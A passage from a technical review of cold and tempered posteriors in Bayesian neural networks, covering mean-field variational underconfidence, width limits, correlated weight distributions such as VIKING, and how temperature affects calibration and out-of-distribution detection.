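Noci and colleagues conclude that the effect has no single cause. They produced it separately with simulated curation, augmentation and small training sets, so any one of them can cause it, but none is necessary. They therefore do not expect a simple fix. Kapoor and colleagues go further and question whether the effect is a problem. They argue that no realistic model is exactly right, so it would be surprising if T = 1 were always best.

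They disagree about the film reviews, however. Noci and colleagues cite that experiment as an example of the effect without augmentation, but Kapoor and colleagues reply that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo showed no such effect on the same task. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the sampler may have been partly responsible for the original result, even though it passed its diagnostics.

Recent accounts also differ on how settled the question is. In *Position*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) attribute much of the effect to data augmentation and the choice of likelihood in classification, rather than to a flaw in the Bayes posterior as a target. They argue for wider use of sampling methods, which would be less attractive if the posterior being sampled were poor. Arbel and colleagues say in their primer that the effect is not completely explained. The evidence supports Sommer and Rügamer fairly well on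 standard image benchmarks, but results with small training sets show that their explanation is incomplete.

The effect also occurs outside supervised classification. In *Priors Matter*, Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) found that cooling improved performance in Bayesian deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to predict the future reward of each possible action. Human curation of labels cannot explain this result, because the network learns from rewards and its own predictions. They also found that the errors often violated the usual assumption of Gaussian noise.

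### When cooling helps calibration and when it harms it

For regression with a Gaussian process, the best temperature has a simple formula. In the set-up of Adlam and colleagues, as in linear regression, tempering only multiplies each predicted variance by T. Minimising the average negative log-likelihood over test points then gives

best T = average of (squared error / predicted variance at T = 1)

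Suppose the predicted variance is 1 everywhere but the average squared error is only 0.04. The model is underconfident, and cooling to T = 0.04 corrects this. Cooling further to T = 0.01 makes the model overconfident. If the errors are Gaussian, its 95% intervals would contain only about 67% of the true values. If the squared errors are already as large as the predicted variances, any cooling does harm.

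The same reasoning applies to classification, but the formula doesn't carry over. Suppose there are two classes, a photograph has one training label, and all probabilities for that label were equally plausible beforehand. The model's confidence in the label is then 0.67 at β = 1 and 0.92 at β = 0.1. If the labels are always right, 0.67 is much too low and cooling helps. If one label in five is wrong, the confidence should be 0.80, so the best value is β = 1/3, and β = 0.1 makes the model overconfident.

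Cooling should therefore improve calibration when the labels are clean and augmentation or a strong prior has left the Bayes posterior underconfident. These conditions held in the CIFAR-10 experiment, where the ECE fell. Cooling is likely to harm calibration when the labels are noisy or the posterior already fits the data closely. Aitchison's experiment with random labels is consistent with this, since the β with the best likelihood moved back towards 1 as he added noise, although he did not measure the ECE.

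The best temperature can also depend on the measure of calibration. Nabarro and colleagues note that the ECE often disagrees with accuracy and likelihood in work on cold posteriors. The ECE depends on absolute gaps between probabilities, whereas the log-likelihood is more sensitive to errors about rare events. For example, a forecast of 40% for an event that happens 60% of the time has an absolute gap about 200 times as large as a forecast of 0.001% for an event that happens 0.1% of the time, but it lowers the expected log-likelihood only about 22 times as much. In a medical or safety application, the error about the rare event may be more dangerous, and someone who chooses a temperature for its low ECE could miss it.

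## Does the mean-field approximation create its own need for tempering?

The explanations in the previous section involve the prior, the likelihood or the treatment of the data. In variational inference, the mean-field approximation may be another cause. It assumes that the weights are independent, which can by itself make predictions on familiar inputs too uncertain, so that cooling improves them even if the prior and the likelihood are correct. This cannot explain the results of Wenzel and colleagues, whose sampler does not make that assumption, but it may be one reason why many users of variational inference set β below 1.

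Odgers and colleagues show that mean-field approximations are overconfident about the weights, as the textbook view holds, but not always about the predictions. They are overconfident about the weights because the divergence from q to the posterior is very large if q puts probability where the posterior has almost none, so the best q tends to shrink until it fits inside the posterior.

### An example with two weights

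Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and each weight has the prior N(0, 1). In every training example the two inputs are equal, so the labels constrain the sum of the weights but not their difference. Let the data add a precision of 100 along the diagonal w₁ = w₂.

For a new input of length 1 along the diagonal, the exact posterior variance of the prediction is 1/(1 + 100) = 0.0099. For an input of length 1 at right angles to the diagonal, such as (0.71, −0.71), the data provide no information and the variance keeps its prior value of 1. This difference comes from a posterior correlation of −0.98 between the weights, so if w₁ is higher than expected, w₂ must be lower by about the same amount.

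A mean-field distribution cannot represent that correlation. The training loss has a curvature of 50 with respect to each weight, so the balance equation for mean-field widths gives each weight a variance of 1/(1 + 50) = 0.0196. Since the two variances are equal and the weights are independent, every input of length 1 gets the same predictive variance, whatever its direction.

| Input of length 1 | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Temperature T that corrects it |
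|---|---|---|---|
| Along the data | 0.0099 | 0.0196 | 0.505 |
| Across the data | 1 | 0.0196 | 51 |

The mean-field variance is about twice as large as it should be for familiar inputs and 51 times too small for unfamiliar ones. Cooling to T = 0.505 corrects the first error but roughly doubles the second. T multiplies both variances by the same factor, so no single temperature can correct both or give the unfamiliar inputs a higher variance than the familiar ones.

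Likelihood tempering does no better here. It changes the mean-field variance to 1/(1 + 50/β) for both inputs. At β = 0.5 the variance is 0.0099, which is correct along the data, but no finite β raises it to 1.

### The general result for linear regression

Odgers and colleagues study linear regression with any number P of weights, a known noise variance σ² and the same Gaussian prior for every weight. The exact posterior is a Gaussian with P principal directions v₁ to v_P, at right angles to each other, and a variance δ_q along each. The best mean-field Gaussian has the same mean as the exact posterior, so only the variances differ. Its variance d_p for weight p satisfies

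1/d_p = Σ_q a_pq / δ_q

Here a_pq is the squared cosine of the angle between the axis of weight p and the direction v_q, and for each weight these values sum to 1. The mean-field variance of a weight is therefore a weighted harmonic mean of the exact variances along the directions v_q. A harmonic mean stays close to its smallest values. In the two-weight example, the harmonic mean of 0.0099 and 1 is 0.0196, while the true variance of each weight is their ordinary average, 0.505.

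A harmonic mean never exceeds the ordinary average, so the mean-field variance of a single weight is never too large. The mean-field variance of the prediction is also too small on average when test inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. Both results agree with the textbook view.

However, a harmonic mean is also never below the smallest value. The smallest δ belongs to the direction that the data determine best, which with this prior is the direction in which the training inputs vary most. Along that direction, the mean-field variance equals or exceeds the exact variance.

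The errors in different directions are also linked. Let R(x) be the mean-field predictive variance at x divided by the exact one. Then

(1/P) Σ_q R(v_q) = 1

In the example, the two ratios are 1.98 and 0.02, which average 1. If there are 1,000 directions and the approximation gives 90% of the right variance in 999 of them, the ratio in the last one must be about 101. An approximation that is slightly overconfident in many directions must therefore be severely underconfident in a few. Odgers and colleagues prove the identity in a few lines but say they have no intuitive explanation for it.

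Their main theorem concerns the average over the n training inputs, which stands for test data of the same kind. On that average, the mean-field predictive variance is at least as large as the exact one. The proof also gives the size of the gap. If s² is the prior variance, V_exact is the sum of the weights' variances under the exact posterior and V_MF is the same sum under the mean-field approximation, then

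average excess variance = σ² / (n s²) × (V_exact − V_MF)

So the more the approximation understates the uncertainty about the weights, the more it overstates the uncertainty of the predictions on familiar inputs. The gap is zero only if the weights are independent in the exact posterior. The theorem holds only on average, so some training inputs may still get too little variance.

### More weights make it worse

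The two-weight example extends to P weights if the training inputs still lie along one line that makes the same angle with every axis. The mean-field variance for an input of length 1 becomes 1/(1 + 100/P). With 1,024 weights, this is 0.911, although the exact variance along the data is still 0.0099. The mean-field variance is therefore 92 times too large for familiar inputs, and correcting this would take T = 0.011. For inputs perpendicular to the data, it is nearly right, because the exact variance is 1. Odgers and colleagues prove that as P grows, the mean-field variance in this set-up approaches the prior variance for every input.

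They measured the harm to predictions in simulations with 2 and 1,024 dimensions, each averaged over 10,000 repetitions. For familiar test inputs, the best temperature was below 1 in both, but it was much lower in 1,024 dimensions. There, mean-field predictions without cooling (T = 1) had a far worse log-likelihood than those from cooling all the way to the MAP estimate, which has no uncertainty about the weights.

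In a second experiment, they fitted a curve with a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions. The exact posterior gave almost the same predictions with 16 functions as with 1,024. The mean-field intervals were about right with 16 and far too wide with 1,024.

They then used 500 bell-shaped functions on real regression problems from the public UCI dataset repository. To create unfamiliar inputs, they sorted each dataset by one feature and held out one end. For 15 random splits of the rest, they tried 100 temperatures to find the one that brought the mean-field predictions closest to the exact ones, by several measures of distance.

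| Experiment | Best T, familiar inputs | Best T, unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | below 1 | above 1 |
| 1,024 dimensions | far below 1 | about 1 |
| UCI regression, 500 functions | below 1 | higher than for familiar inputs, often above 1 |

For the UCI datasets, the "best" temperature is the one that brings the approximation closest to the exact posterior, which is not necessarily the one that gives the most accurate predictions. The experiment is therefore a clean test of the approximation, but it doesn't measure how much a user would gain from the corrected temperature.

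There is less evidence from neural networks. Odgers and colleagues used IVON to train two networks, one with layers of 16 units and one with layers of 512, on points from a sine curve. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but the larger network had much wider intervals where there were training points, as the linear theory predicts. They call the result preliminary, and without the exact posteriors for comparison, one can't tell how much of the extra width is an error.

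### Wide networks that ignore the data

In linear regression, the mean-field approximation gets the average prediction right and only the variance wrong. In networks with hidden layers, it can get the average wrong too. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* for regression with Gaussian noise and odd activation functions, such as tanh, for which reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. For a fixed training set, the predictions of the best mean-field distribution converge to those of the prior as the layers become wider, whereas the exact posterior converges to a Gaussian process posterior, which still reflects the data.

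The argument is simplest for one hidden layer of M tanh units. The output is the sum of the units' contributions divided by √M, and every weight has the prior N(0, 1). Because a mean-field distribution makes the weights independent, a unit's average contribution is the mean of its output weight times the average of its tanh value. If the unit's input weights have mean zero, positive and negative tanh values cancel and the average contribution is zero. q must therefore shift the means in both layers to move the average prediction away from zero, and shifting a mean by μ adds μ²/2 to the complexity term.

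Coker and colleagues derive the following bound for an input x with D features:

|average prediction| ≤ (2/3) × √((1 + ‖x‖²/D) / M) × KL(q || p)

For an input with ‖x‖²/D = 1, an average prediction of 1 requires a complexity term of at least 10.6 nats with 100 hidden units, 106 nats with 10,000 and 1,061 nats with a million. Because the prior itself has a complexity of zero, the best q never has a complexity term larger than the amount by which it reduces the training loss relative to the prior. That reduction has a limit that depends on the dataset but not on M. In a wide enough network, fitting the data would therefore increase the complexity term by more than it reduced the training loss.

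This complexity penalty comes from the independence assumption. In a linear network with a single input equal to 1, q could instead give each unit's input and output weights a small correlation of 1/√M. The units' contributions would then add up to an average prediction of 1, with a complexity term of only about half a nat at any large width. A mean-field distribution can't include such correlations, although the exact posterior can.

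On a dataset of two points with labels −1 and +1, Coker and colleagues found that the predictions of networks with more than about 1,000 hidden units were within roughly 0.01 of the prior mean of zero. On two UCI datasets and several synthetic ones, tanh networks fitted the data worse as they became wider. Coker and colleagues suggest that setting β below 1 may work partly by undoing this excessive pull towards the prior.

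The theorem does not cover ReLU because ReLU is not an odd function. A ReLU unit has a positive average output even under the prior, so q can move the prediction by shifting every output weight by 1/√M, which again adds a total of half a nat to the complexity term. Coker and colleagues used this to construct a dataset that a mean-field ReLU network can fit at any width. On the two-point dataset, however, a very wide ReLU network stayed close to the prior, and on every dataset they tried, wider ReLU networks fitted worse. It is unclear whether those networks were converging to the prior or failing in some other way.

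The theorem also has little bearing on widths in common use. With n training examples and L hidden layers, it requires the width M to be much larger than n^(L+1), up to a constant. For 1,000 examples and one hidden layer, that is well over a million units. The problem appears in the experiments at much smaller widths, but on small datasets. For classification, Coker and colleagues prove only that the mean and variance of the network's output approach their prior values, and only for a two-class (logistic) likelihood.

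### How small must β be?

Lowering β makes complexity cheaper, so a small enough β must allow a wide network to fit its data. Zhang and Randrianarisoa calculate how small, for networks with one hidden layer of M linear units. They let β fall with width as

β = τ/M^c

for positive constants τ and c, and they ask which values recover the mean and the variance of the exact posterior at β = 1. In the limit of infinite width, that posterior is the one from ordinary Bayesian linear regression, so the right answer is known.

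They first prove that at the minimum of the free energy, at most one hidden unit has non-zero means. That unit produces the entire average prediction, and the others add only variance. At β = 1, if the network is wide enough, no unit has non-zero means and the average prediction is zero.

The mean and the variance respond to β at different rates. By the argument above, moving the average prediction by a fixed amount increases the complexity term in proportion to √M, so the move lowers the free energy only once β is below τ*/√M. The constant τ* is higher if there are more data, less noise or a stronger relation between inputs and labels. The variance depends on the output weights of all the idle units. Each of these weights has a prior precision of M, to which n examples with noise variance σ² add about n/(σ²β). This addition remains comparable to the prior precision only if 1/β grows as fast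 as M.

Zhang and Randrianarisoa illustrate the result with 40 examples, two input features and a noise variance of 20. At their test input, the least-squares prediction, which ignores the prior, is 2.051. The possible limits are:

| Schedule for β | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| c < 1/2 | 0 (prior) | 0.5 (prior) |
| c = 1/2, τ ≥ τ* | 0 (prior) | 0.5 (prior) |
| c = 1/2, τ < τ* | (1 − τ/τ*) × 2.051 | 0.5 (prior) |
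| 1/2 < c < 1 | 2.051 (least squares) | 0.5 (prior) |
| c = 1 | 2.051 (least squares) | between 0 and 0.5, depending on τ |
| c > 1 | 2.051 (least squares) | 0 |
| Exact posterior, for comparison | 1.026 | 0.25 |

β falls faster with width as c increases. When c is below 1/2, the data have no effect on the network's predictions. At c = 1/2 the data start to move the mean, and τ = τ*/2 gives the correct value of 1.026, but the variance is still that of the prior. When c is between 1/2 and 1, the mean fits the data with no influence from the prior, while the variance remains that of the prior. At c = 1 the data also affect the variance, and τ = 2.62 gives the correct value of 0.25, but the mean is twice what it should be. When c is above 1, all the sampled networks make the same prediction.

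No schedule of this form recovers both the right mean and the right variance. At a width of 10,000, the limiting formulas give the right variance at β = 0.00026, but the right mean requires a β more than 50 times as large. Published rules that make β proportional to 1/M, such as one by Harvey and colleagues, correspond to the row for c = 1.

The conflict is serious mainly when data are scarce. In this set-up, the exact mean is the least-squares prediction multiplied by (n/σ²)/(n/σ² + d), where d is the number of input features. The factor is 0.5 in the simulation, which has few and very noisy examples. With 1,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, it would be 0.998, and a user who chose β to get the variance right would lose almost nothing.

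The phases are sharp only at infinite width. In the simulation with c = 0.95, the variance should return to 0.5 as the width goes to infinity, but it first fell to 0.29 at a width of about 1,000 and had risen only to 0.356 at a width of 268 million. At realistic widths, one could easily mistake this schedule for one that gives nearly the right variance.

These calculations rely on simplifications. Odgers and colleagues assume a linear model with the correct prior and noise level. Zhang and Randrianarisoa's model has a hidden layer but no nonlinearity, and they hold the number of examples fixed as the width grows, whereas large networks usually have large training sets. They also rescale the input features to be uncorrelated with equal variance, and they describe the best possible q, which gradient descent may not find. They temper only the likelihood, so it is unknown whether a cold posterior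 could recover both quantities in a wide network. The results show that the mean-field approximation can create a need for tempering, but not how much it contributes to that need in practical image classifiers.

### Weight distributions with correlations

If independence is the problem, a distribution that allows correlations should help. There is reason to expect strong correlations in neural networks, because different weights can give the same output. In a network that computes w₁ × ReLU(w₂x), the weights (2, 3) and (1, 6) give the same output for every x, so the data can determine the product of the weights but not the weights themselves. *VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) designs a distribution around this freedom to change the weights without changing the output.

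At the current mean of q, they divide all possible small changes to the weights into two groups. Changes in the first group leave the loss on each training example the same, and changes in the second group alter it. VIKING has one standard deviation for each group, σ_free and σ_data, instead of one for each weight. To draw a network, the program

1. draws a random vector with one N(0, 1) number per weight;
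2. projects it onto the loss-preserving directions, which splits it into a free part and a remainder;
3. adds σ_free times the free part and σ_data times the remainder to the mean.

In the two-weight example, the loss-preserving direction is perpendicular to the data. Setting σ_free² = 1 and σ_data² = 0.0099 reproduces the exact posterior, which no mean-field distribution can do. VIKING is in one sense simpler than a mean-field Gaussian because it has only two adjustable variances, but its projection lets it represent correlations across all the weights.

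The projection is the computationally demanding step. It depends on the whole training set and must be recomputed whenever the mean changes. Fadel and colleagues approximate it with one minibatch at a time, mixing fresh noise into the previous random vector. Each projection takes ten iterations of a solver, and each iteration needs a backpropagation pass.

An earlier method by Miani and colleagues, which we can call a projected posterior, sets σ_data to zero and adds the random changes to a network that has already finished training. In the two-weight example, it would have a variance of 0 along the data and 1 across it. Fadel and colleagues compared both methods with IVON and with an ordinary network. The average negative log-likelihood on familiar test images, where lower is better, was:

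| Training data | Ordinary network | IVON | Projected posterior | VIKING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.070 | 0.043 | 1.225 | 0.055 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.410 | 0.335 | 1.529 | 0.332 |
| SVHN | 0.201 | 0.302 | 0.191 | 0.177 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.536 | 0.817 | 2.643 | 0.407 |

VIKING's advantage over IVON was largest on SVHN and CIFAR-10, where the networks had more weights. On those two datasets, IVON was worse than the ordinary network. With a network of 21.8 million weights trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, VIKING scored 0.403 and IVON 0.656. (The log-likelihood is a safer comparison here than the published ECE. For the ordinary network on MNIST, the reported ECE is 0.247, but with an accuracy of 0.986 and an average confidence of 0.996, the usual definition cannot give more than 0.018.)

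For unfamiliar inputs, the score for VIKING and IVON was the largest variance among the class probabilities. The AUROCs, averaged over three unfamiliar datasets in each of the first two rows, were:

| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Ordinary network | IVON | Projected posterior | VIKING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three others | 0.917 | 0.937 | 0.883 | 0.950 |
| Fashion-MNIST, three others | 0.726 | 0.802 | 0.916 | 0.885 |
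| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.778 | 0.714 | 0.800 | 0.805 |

VIKING beat IVON in all three rows. The projected posterior detected unfamiliar images best for Fashion-MNIST, although its predictions on familiar clothing were the worst of the four. This is probably because its random changes preserve the training loss only if they are small. Larger ones damage predictions on familiar images but can still leave more disagreement on unfamiliar ones.

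Fadel and colleagues also found that the variances IVON learned on CIFAR-10 were nearly the same for all weights. The mean-field variances in the two-weight example are also equal, so they cannot distinguish an input along the data from one across it. Odgers and colleagues suggest that the underconfidence they describe may explain the success of methods like VIKING.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of correlations, because the methods differed in other ways. VIKING started from a network already given 20 or 50 passes of ordinary training, and it learned the width of the prior along with the weights. The deep ensemble also looks weaker than it should. Its loss on Fashion-MNIST was 0.670, against 0.410 for a single ordinary network. Averaging the members' probabilities can never give a higher loss than the average of their individual losses, so either the members were worse on average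 than that single network or the loss was computed differently. The OOD comparison did not include a deep ensemble.

The most important difference is that IVON ran at β = 1, whereas Fadel and colleagues tuned VIKING's complexity weight and settled on 0.00001 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 0.000001 for SVHN and CIFAR-10, and 0.0000001 for the largest network. They report that the complexity term otherwise tends to dominate training, and that this gets worse as networks grow. If their program averages the loss over examples instead of summing it, these values are equivalent to a β of about 0.6 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10 on a summed loss. Either way, the best β for CIFAR-10 was far below 1 even though the weight distribution was no longer mean-field, so assuming independent weights cannot be the only reason for tempering. To measure how much that assumption contributes, one would have to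 train VIKING and a mean-field network over the same range of β and see whether VIKING's best value is closer to 1.

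## Does changing the weight improve detection of unfamiliar inputs?

People usually choose β or T for its effect on familiar inputs. Whether the same choice helps with unfamiliar inputs depends on what they need the uncertainty for. Someone who regards the exact posterior as the right answer wants the approximation to match its uncertainty on every input. Someone building a detector needs unfamiliar inputs to get higher uncertainty scores than familiar ones. Someone who already runs a detector with a fixed threshold needs the false alarm rate not to change.

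Changing the temperature can help with one of these aims without helping with the others. In the linear regressions of Odgers and colleagues, for example, a temperature above 1 often brought the mean-field approximation closer to the exact posterior on unfamiliar inputs. This improved the match, but a warmer posterior does not necessarily detect those inputs better, and in linear regression it can't.

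### When temperature cannot change the ranking

Suppose each input's score is the variance of the sampled networks' predictions. In linear regression, setting the temperature of the whole posterior to T multiplies the variance at T = 1 by T at every input, for both the exact posterior and its mean-field approximation. This keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. The FPR@95 doesn't change either, because its threshold is also multiplied by T.

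If the threshold on predictive variance stays fixed, changing T changes the rate of false alarms. Suppose a model has one input feature and familiar inputs come from N(0, 1). The predictive variance is then proportional to x², and the threshold that lets 95% of familiar inputs pass is at |x| = 1.96. If the user keeps this threshold but raises T from 1 to 2, the detector flags every input beyond 1.39, including 17% of the familiar ones. At T = 0.5 it flags only inputs beyond 2.77, including 0.6% of the familiar ones, so it misses an unfamiliar input at 2.5 that it caught at T = 1. Resetting the threshold after each change of T restores the original detector exactly.

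Wider error bars away from the data are weak evidence of better detection, because the error bars may have widened by the same factor everywhere. In linear regression, some scores do not depend on T at all. For example, Raina and Schmah score the average of the networks' outputs, which does not change with T.

### Separation in the two-weight example

In the earlier two-weight model, all the training inputs lie along one diagonal. The mean-field variance is the same along that diagonal as across it for every value of β and T, so changing either one cannot make this approximation detect unfamiliar inputs.

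The exact posterior does have different variances in the two directions. Changing T multiplies both variances by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Under likelihood tempering, the precision is 1 + 100/β along the data and keeps its prior value of 1 across the data. The variance for an unfamiliar input is therefore 1 + 100/β times the variance for a familiar input of the same length, and lowering β increases this ratio.

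If all inputs had the same length, the exact posterior would rank them perfectly at any β. With varying lengths, a familiar input far from the origin can have a higher variance than an unfamiliar one close to it. Suppose the distance from the origin, with its sign, follows N(0, 1) for both kinds of input. If r is the ratio of the two variances, the AUROC is then (2/π) × arctan(√r), which gives:

| β or T | Variance ratio, likelihood tempering | AUROC, likelihood tempering | AUROC, whole posterior tempered | AUROC, mean-field |
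|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,001 | 0.980 | 0.937 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 101 | 0.937 | 0.937 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.814 | 0.937 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.608 | 0.937 | 0.5 |

So a lower β improves detection in this example, even though it narrows the posterior. Detection depends on how much more the posterior narrows for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones.

A mean-field approximation could benefit in the same way if the directions in the data lined up with single weights. If the data determined the first weight with a precision of 100 and did not constrain the second, the two variances would have the same ratio of 1 + 100/β. But if the data constrain every weight much more strongly than the prior does, the balance equation gives each weight a variance of roughly β divided by the curvature of the loss. β then multiplies all the variances by nearly the same factor, as T does, so the ranking hardly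 changes.

### Why real networks do not follow these rules

Observation noise is the mildest complication. The variance of a predicted label is T × v(x) plus the noise variance, which T does not affect. Noise that is the same for every input does not change the ranking, but many regression networks predict a separate noise level for each input, and this can change the order. For example, a familiar but noisy input might have v = 0.01 and a noise variance of 0.5, while an unfamiliar input has v = 0.1 and a predicted noise variance of 0.2. At T = 1 the total variances are 0.51 and 0.30, so the familiar input is wrongly ranked as less familiar. At T = 10 they are 0.6 and 1.2, which is the right order. Leaving the noise out of the score also gives the right order, at any temperature.

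The softmax can reverse the order too, because it converts the logits into probabilities that cannot exceed 1. Suppose there are two classes, and the difference between their logits varies across the sampled networks as a Gaussian, with mean 2 and variance 0.5 for a familiar photograph and mean 4 and variance 5 for an unfamiliar one. At T = 1, the ensemble's confidence is 0.86 for the familiar photograph and 0.92 for the unfamiliar one. If T = 10 multiplies both variances by ten, the confidences become 0.76 and 0.71, so the ensemble is now less confident about the unfamiliar photograph.

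In this simplified model, the ranking depends only on the average logits at very low T, and on the average divided by the standard deviation at very high T. Raising T therefore helps a confidence-based detector if the spread of the logits carries information about unfamiliarity that their average lacks, and hurts it if the average is the better signal.

In a network with hidden layers, the variances themselves stop being proportional to T. The simplest case is a signal that passes through two independent weights, whose product has variance

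m₁²v₂ + m₂²v₁ + v₁v₂

for means m and variances v. Multiplying both v's by T multiplies the first two terms by T but the last by T². Suppose a familiar input uses a path whose weights have mean 1 and variance 0.1, and an unfamiliar input uses an idle path whose weights have mean 0 and variance 0.4. At T = 1 the output variances are 0.21 and 0.16. At T = 10 they are 3 and 16.

Theory therefore does not predict whether cooling or warming will help a given image classifier. That has to come from experiments.

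### A temperature sweep across networks and priors

The most direct experiments are in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin, Ober and colleagues, 2021). The researchers mainly wanted to find better priors, but they measured accuracy, likelihood, calibration and OOD detection at each temperature. They tempered the whole posterior, so their results are about T rather than β.

They trained a small fully connected network with 100 units per hidden layer and a small convolutional network on MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST clothing, and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with flipped and cropped copies. For each combination of network, dataset, prior and temperature, they ran five separate chains of Langevin dynamics and kept 250 sampled networks from each. For the digit classifiers, they used clothing images as the unfamiliar inputs and rotated digits to test calibration.

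They present the results as curves. The directions, for the standard Gaussian prior in the fully connected networks and as a general trend in the other two kinds, were:

| Network and training data | Calibration with cooling | OOD detection with cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | worse | worse |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | better | worse |
| Convolutional, MNIST | worse | worse |
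| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | better | worse |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | worse | better |

Calibration and detection moved in opposite directions in three of the five rows. A user who cooled the clothing classifier to improve its calibration would have made it worse at detecting unfamiliar images. The CIFAR-10 row also differs from the result of Wenzel and colleagues, who lowered the ECE by cooling the same kind of network. Different test images might explain this, since Fortuin and colleagues tested calibration on altered images, at least for the digits.

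Temperatures above 1 made performance worse for all the priors considered. The general patterns held with a different activation function and with a prior variance four times larger or smaller.

The choice of prior also affected detection. In the fully connected networks, priors that allow occasional large weights gave better predictions at T = 1 but worse detection of unfamiliar images for Fashion-MNIST. In ResNet-20, a prior that correlates neighbouring weights within each image filter gave by far the best detection at low temperatures. Fortuin and colleagues suggest that the network tends to overfit when the posterior is very cold, and that this prior limits the harm.

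Cooling helped only ResNet-20, possibly because its posterior at T = 1 fits the augmented photographs too loosely. If so, familiar photographs also get uncertain predictions, and a tighter fit would reduce false alarms. This cannot be the whole explanation, because cooling also improved the predictions of the small convolutional networks with Gaussian priors but made their detection worse. The ResNet experiment also differed from the others in its data, size and use of augmentation, any of which might be responsible.

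Sampling was also less reliable in the ResNet with augmentation. Fortuin and colleagues used a diagnostic to check whether the separate chains agreed, in which case it should be no higher than about 1.01. For the loss, it was within that limit in all the small networks but reached 1.07 in this ResNet.

They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with mean-field variational inference, this time varying the weight on the complexity term. Every measure except calibration was far worse than with Langevin dynamics, including OOD detection, and performance was particularly poor at β = 1. The prior made little difference. They attribute this to the independence assumption, which fits the two-weight example. The comparison slightly disadvantages variational inference because each prediction averaged only ten networks.

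### Maximising the entropy of the weights

The opposite strategy is to make the weight distribution as wide as the training data allow. De Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* that common practice makes it too narrow. Users often choose the complexity weight that gives the highest likelihood on held-out familiar data. Two weight distributions can do equally well on such data even though networks drawn from one disagree much more on unfamiliar inputs than networks drawn from the other. Held-out likelihood does not measure this disagreement, and it favors the narrower distribution if the wider one does slightly worse on familiar data.

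Their method, MaxWEnt, starts from an ordinary trained network and keeps its weights as the means. It learns only the widths, by minimising

E_q[L(w)] − λ H(q)

where L is now the average loss per example and H(q) is the entropy. This is the free energy with a flat prior, for which the complexity term is minus the entropy plus a constant. With a flat prior there is no difference between tempering the likelihood and tempering the whole posterior, so λ plays the part of both β and T.

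However, the published values of λ are not on the same scale as β. The program divides λ by the number of weights, and it replaces the entropy with a sum of the widths to make training more stable. The usual published setting of λ = 10 is therefore not ten times the Bayes value.

For linear regression, de Mathelin and colleagues derive the best widths exactly. If a_k² is the average squared value of feature k in the training data, then

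variance of weight k = λ/a_k²

Weights on features that are usually close to zero get wide distributions, because changing them barely affects the training loss. Since λ multiplies every variance equally, it cannot change the ranking of inputs in this model. Raising λ does increase the average training loss, because each feature adds λ to it.

A second version, MaxWEnt-SVD, changes the shape of the distribution. It runs the training data through the network and records the activity of the units in each layer. A singular value decomposition (SVD) then finds the directions in which this activity is large or small, and the method learns one width per direction instead of one per weight. In the two-weight example, the original version gives both weights the same variance. The SVD version limits the variance along the diagonal to λ divided by the average squared size of the data in that direction,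 and does not limit the variance perpendicular to it. For hidden layers, de Mathelin and colleagues also find that the less active a unit is on the training data, the larger the widths of the weights that follow it. An unfamiliar input that strongly activates such a unit therefore produces very different outputs in different sampled networks.

They tested detection on two kinds of regression problem, eight UCI datasets and counting vehicles in traffic-camera images. They split each UCI dataset's inputs along their main direction of variation into a middle half and two outer quarters. In one test they trained on the middle and treated the outer quarters as unfamiliar, and in the other they did the reverse. In the vehicle-counting problem, the unfamiliar images came from new cameras, showed a large vehicle blocking the view, or were taken later in the day, when rain had reached the lens.

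For comparison, they trained a standard mean-field network with an N(0, 1) prior and chose the weight on its complexity term by validation likelihood, from seven values between 0.001 and 1,000. The score was the total predictive variance, including the noise that each network predicted. The AUROCs were:

| Method | UCI, outer parts unfamiliar | UCI, middle unfamiliar | New cameras | Large vehicles | Rain |
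|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.759 | 0.676 | 0.521 | 0.779 | 0.775 |
| Mean-field, tuned complexity weight | 0.789 | 0.507 | 0.510 | 0.623 | 0.767 |
| MaxWEnt | 0.776 | 0.590 | 0.512 | 0.787 | 0.773 |
| MaxWEnt-SVD | 0.882 | 0.861 | 0.923 | 0.870 | 0.857 |

Replacing the tuned complexity term with one that strongly favours entropy clearly improved detection in two of the five columns and made little difference in the others. Changing the directions in which the distribution could widen improved detection in all five. For new cameras, the share of unfamiliar images that passed without a warning fell from 95.4% with MaxWEnt to 29.4% with MaxWEnt-SVD. Both methods used λ = 10, so this improvement came from the shape of the distribution, not from a change in the weight.

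Comparing the first MaxWEnt version with the mean-field network doesn't isolate the effect of the weight either, because the mean-field network also learned its means, had a Gaussian prior and used a different stopping rule. The UCI figures come from one run per dataset, although averaging over eight datasets makes them steadier.

### What happened when λ varied

De Mathelin and colleagues also trained MaxWEnt-SVD with different values of λ on the three traffic-camera problems. Larger values generally gave a higher AUROC, a lower FPR@95 and higher entropy. Detection often improved when the entropy rose sharply during training. The value of λ with the lowest validation loss did not give the best detection, which supports their criticism of choosing the weight by validation likelihood.

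At λ = 1,000 the training loss became unstable in all three problems, which set an upper limit on λ. To prevent this, their program stops once the validation loss exceeds that of the original network by more than a margin for statistical error. With this rule, the run at λ = 1,000 stopped so early that it ended with less entropy than the run at λ = 100. They recommend choosing the λ that gives the highest entropy while keeping the validation loss within that margin. This choice requires no unfamiliar data.

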